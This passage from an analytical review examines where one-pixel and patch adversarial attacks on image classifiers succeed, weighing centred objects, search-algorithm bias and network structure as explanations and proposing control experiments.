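| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 18.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 11.19 | 10.71 | 6.90 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 3.81 | 3.81 | 1.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 3.57 | 3.10 | 0.95 |

Searching only the foreground hardly lowered the success rate, while searching only the background lowered it by 38% to 73%. This fits the idea that weak pixels are central because objects are. But Wang and colleagues did not correct for the sizes of the two regions. A larger region contains more pixels that might work, and fewer of its candidates are wasted, because the program ignored any change outside the permitted region. Testing the same number of random pixels in each region would make the comparison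 fair.

The figures also show that some images are vulnerable almost everywhere. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the foreground and background rates add up to 59.8%, compared with 43.4% for the whole image. If the whole-image search missed no vulnerable images, 16.4% of images had a working pixel in both regions, which is 90% of the images with a working background pixel. These images are probably close to the boundary between two classes, so changing a pixel in any of many places is enough to move them across it.

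A central cluster could also come from the search itself. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014) calls an algorithm's tendency to favour some areas regardless of fitness structural bias. Caraffini, Kononova and Corne (2019), in *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution*, tested for it by giving every candidate a random score. No area is then better than another, so the best points from many runs of an unbiased algorithm should be spread evenly. Most versions of Differential Evolution passed, and only one was clearly biased. That version moves candidates towards the current best, but the version used for one-pixel attacks does not.

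A single step of DE does favour the centre, however. If the population is spread evenly over the image, the formula A + 0.5 × (B − C) lets a middle column receive children from points A on both sides, but an edge column from only one. The middle column therefore receives twice as many children as an edge column, and the centre of the image receives four times as many as a corner. About 31% of the children land outside the image, and how the program handles them changes the pattern again.

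CMA-ES may have a stronger preference for the centre of its search range. In *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance*, van Stein, Thomson and Kononova (2024) ran the random-score test on 435,456 CMA-ES configurations. An automatic classifier labelled 82% of them as biased towards the centre and only 9% as unbiased. The classifier makes some mistakes, but a central bias is plausible because the range is a box and an elliptical cloud of candidates rarely reaches its corners. In a few-pixel attack, the variables include each changed pixel's coordinates, so this bias would draw the search towards the middle of the image. In a whole-image attack, the centre of the range is the unperturbed image, so the bias would make the perturbation fainter.

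Sampling probably doesn't fully explain Vargas and Su's result, because their failed attacks used the same search but ended further from the centre. In Wang and colleagues' whole-image attacks on CIFAR-10, successful runs needed only 1.4 to 1.6 generations on average, so differential evolution had little time to move away from its evenly spread starting positions.

The network may also respond more strongly to central pixels, regardless of what they show. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time over an image with a border of zeros covers an interior pixel nine times, an edge pixel six times and a corner pixel four times. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes how this difference grows over many layers, because pixels in the middle of a receptive field reach the output by more paths. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021)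 reports that the border also gives the network information about position. *Mind the Pad* (2020) reports that uneven borders can distort the feature maps and make small objects harder to detect.

### A control for the centre effect

One test would replace the search by trying the eight extreme colours at every position, which takes 8,192 queries per CIFAR-10 image. A second would repeat this after moving the object away from the centre, to separate the effect of the object from that of the network. A third would run the original search on random scores, with the same settings and the same treatment of candidates that fall outside the image. The table shows where each explanation predicts the successful or best-scoring pixels will be.

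| Explanation | Exhaustive map, original image | Exhaustive map, object moved | Search on random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred objects | Near the centre | On the moved object | Evenly spread |
| The network's response to position | Near the centre | Near the centre | Evenly spread |
| The search's sampling | Evenly spread | Evenly spread | Near the centre |

The answer may be a mixture, in which case the maps would show how large each part is. Moving an object leaves a gap in the background, which should be filled in several ways to check that the filling itself doesn't create weak pixels. Retraining the network on randomly shifted images would also help, because it should weaken a preference for the centre that the network learned from its training images but not one caused by the borders.

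Two maps for each of 1,000 images would take about 16.4 million queries. In *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier*, Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues (2021) tested 576 million changes to a single image in about five hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 16.4 million queries would take less than ten minutes.

### One image, one network or a whole dataset

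"Vulnerable place" can refer to a single image, a network or a dataset. Let w(x, p) be 1 if some colour at position p changes the label that a network gives to image x, and 0 otherwise. For one image, the weak places are simply the positions where w is 1. Averaging over N images gives

V(p) = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ, p).

A high V(p) means that this network is often vulnerable at position p in these images. If V(p) stays high when the images show something else, the weakness comes from the network. If V(p) is high for many different networks trained on the same images, the more likely cause is how the dataset presents its objects.

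Alatalo and colleagues attacked a modified ResNet-50 that detects dividing cells in 64 × 64 pixel images of breast tissue. In the 3,871 attacks that reduced the score for a dividing cell to below 0.9, the chosen pixels lay close to the centre, with a standard deviation of about 8 pixels in each direction, compared with about 18 if they had been evenly spread. Alatalo and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which was prepared with the relevant feature in the middle of each image. Another network trained on the same images would probably have the same weakness.

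The attacked pixels also tended to form a checkerboard pattern. When the aim was to hide a dividing cell, DE chose a pixel with two even coordinates in 5,334 of 5,343 cases, about four times as many as expected by chance. The preference was weaker in the opposite attack, where 61.4% of the chosen pixels had even coordinates. Alatalo and colleagues first suspected an error in their program, but their near-exhaustive maps of a few images showed the same pattern, which rules out the search as the cause. They suggest that the pattern comes from layers whose filters move two pixels at a time, so that a weakness in one filter recurs at every second pixel. If so, a different filter spacing should change the pattern.

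The maps differed considerably between images. In one image, changing a single pixel inside a dark spot near the centre lowered the score from 0.987 to 0.269. In another, which had a larger dark spot, no single-pixel change lowered the score by more than 0.0002, and the slight effects were at the spot's edge. Changing a pixel near the centre therefore did not always lower the score much, even in this dataset.

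In perturbed training images, another kind of location matters across the dataset because a new colour there marks the class. A network trained on clean images is not necessarily sensitive to a change at that location.

### Sensitivity maps for vision transformers

In vision transformers, the pattern of sensitivity repeats from patch to patch, and pixels in the middle of a patch are more sensitive than those at its edges. Deng and Zhou (2024) found this in *One Pixel is All I Need* by adding up the gradients for 1,000 photographs, and separately for 1,000 images of random noise, to map where a network is sensitive regardless of what the image shows.

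The pattern repeats because the first layer applies the same weights W to every patch. The slope of the network's output with respect to pixel value q in a patch is

Σ W_dq g_d, summed over d,

where g_d is the slope with respect to the d-th number that the layer produces for that patch. If the weights for q are small, the slope tends to be small at that place in every patch. The formula does not explain why the middle of a patch should have larger weights than the edges, which the network must have learned in training.

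Every image passes through the same first layer, so this is a weakness of the network rather than of particular images. But the maps measure only very small changes in pixel values, and a one-pixel attack can change a colour completely. A good test would apply one-pixel changes at all 256 positions within a 16 × 16 patch, in many patches and images, and compare the success rates.

### Patches at every position

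Studies of adversarial patches provide the most extensive data on position. A patch is a small square with an optimised pattern that covers part of the image, so it is much more visible than the perturbations in most evolutionary attacks. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) kept the patterns fixed and moved them over ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels, without using a search. They tested a standard ResNet-50. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which at least one patch position caused an error.

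| Patch size | "Plate" pattern | "Guitar" pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 84% | 94% |
| 25 × 25 | 79% | 82% |
| 10 × 10 | 69% | 71% |

Even with the smallest patch, which covers 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image, the search found a weak place in most images. The number of images behind these figures is unclear, because the full design would need about 19 billion placements, but Kimhi and colleagues report about 110 million forward passes.

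Kimhi and colleagues then tested placing the patch where it covered the most of the object, using a separate network to identify the object's pixels. With the large "Plate" patch, this rule fooled ResNet-50 on 46% of images, compared with 39% for a random position and 32% for the best of four positions at preset distances from the centre of the image. A position that worked existed for 84% of images, so the rule often missed one. They note that much of the object is not where the patch does the most harm.

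A patch on the object also hides part of it, which could cause errors whatever the patch's pattern. Repeating the test with plain grey squares would show how much of the 7-point gain over random placement comes from hiding the object. Kimhi and colleagues made full maps for only one network, ResNet-50, so the maps cannot separate its weaknesses from those of the dataset. They propose a suitable test, which is to try the same placements on a second network.

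### Saliency maps

If searches find places that matter to the network, those places should resemble the ones that saliency maps highlight. A saliency map shows how much each part of an image contributes to the network's answer, and is usually calculated from gradients. Recent attacks are often designed on the assumption that salient places are also vulnerable. *IAP* (2025) uses Grad-CAM, together with a measure of how visible a change would be, to decide where to put a patch. *GreedyPixel* ranks pixels by the gradients of a substitute network, and shows that this order works better than a random one as long as the substitute's gradients and the target network's point in broadly similar directions.

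Direct comparisons are less common. *STROKE* (2026) includes Grad-CAM maps for several images before and after a black-box search covered small parts of them. On the clean images, the highlighted regions generally match the main object, and after the attack they often move elsewhere. This shows that the network's prediction now depends on other parts of the image, but testing whether the search covered the most salient places would require comparing the covered pixels with the clean image's map.

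*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares gradients with the measured effects of changing single pixels. The pixels at the top of the gradient ranking were unreliable on attack-resistant ImageNet networks, so a gradient map of the clean image may be a poor guide to where a large change to one pixel will succeed on such networks. Gradients were often much better for estimating how much an already changed pixel contributed to the attack.

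How a saliency map looks also depends on how the network was trained. For a small L-infinity budget, the highest loss an attack can reach is approximately

L(x) + ε Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|.

Adversarial training lowers this quantity, so it penalises the sum of the absolute slopes and drives many of them close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this argument to explain why gradient maps are noisy for an ordinary ResNet-50 but highlight only a few areas after adversarial training. Even if a search picked the same pixels on two networks, their overlap with each network's saliency map could therefore differ.

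Other methods produce maps from the attack itself. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack that changes groups of neighbouring pixels, and presents the changed areas as the regions critical to the network. But the attack is designed to favour compact groups, so the compactness of these areas is weak evidence about the network. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) describes a search that covers one window of the image at a time and concentrates its queries on the parts that seem important. This saves queries but tests other parts less thoroughly, so the search could miss a weak place there.

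*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that vulnerable areas lie mainly in or around the object, and that the image's borders are less sensitive. Its maps show test images chosen for high sensitivity, so they may not be typical.

A fair comparison would rank all the pixels by their measured effect and check how well a saliency map predicts that ranking. It should also run the same check on a fixed map that is bright in the centre and dark at the edges. If the fixed map predicts the ranking equally well, the saliency map and the measured effects may agree only because both are highest near the centre.

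### What the mean and covariance say about location

The final mean and covariance matrix from CMA-ES can mislead about which places in an image are weak. In a whole-image attack, each variable belongs to a fixed pixel value, so the mean shows how far the search has moved that value, but a large movement doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel matters. In the earlier example of a linear slope with 3,072 variables, the mean moved 496σ in the useful direction and 410σ sideways over 400 generations. Dividing each figure by √3,072 gives a typical useful movement of about 8.9σ per variable and a random one of about 7.4σ. A pixel with no effect would therefore move almost as far as a typical pixel that matters.

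Repeating the search would help separate useful movements from random ones, because only the useful ones point the same way in every run. Averaging 16 runs would reduce the random part to about 1.9σ. It is better to average the values before clipping or applying tanh, since either step can push both important and unimportant pixels to the ±ε limit.

The covariance matrix is harder to interpret. Early in a search, CMA-ES increases the variance along directions in which it is making progress, so a large variance may indicate a pixel that matters. Once the matrix has adapted to the curvature of the fitness function, a large variance can instead mean that the pixel hardly affects fitness. Off-diagonal entries show which values the search tends to change together, but not whether either change would work alone. In a search over all the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix changes so little in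 10,000 queries that it contains almost no information about which pixels matter or which values change together.

In a few-pixel attack, the mean of the search distribution includes a pixel's coordinates, but these don't always mark a vulnerable place. If the pixels that work well lie in columns 5 and 27, the mean can stay near column 16 for a while, where a change may have no effect. The variance of the coordinates shows how widely the search is still sampling. It can become small because the search has settled on one pixel, even if a whole region around that pixel is vulnerable.

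One could test whether Chaudhury and Yamasaki's evolved positions are special by running their search from many different starting points and checking whether it returns to the same places. Moving each evolved pixel while keeping its colour, then retraining the network, would show how much the position contributes.
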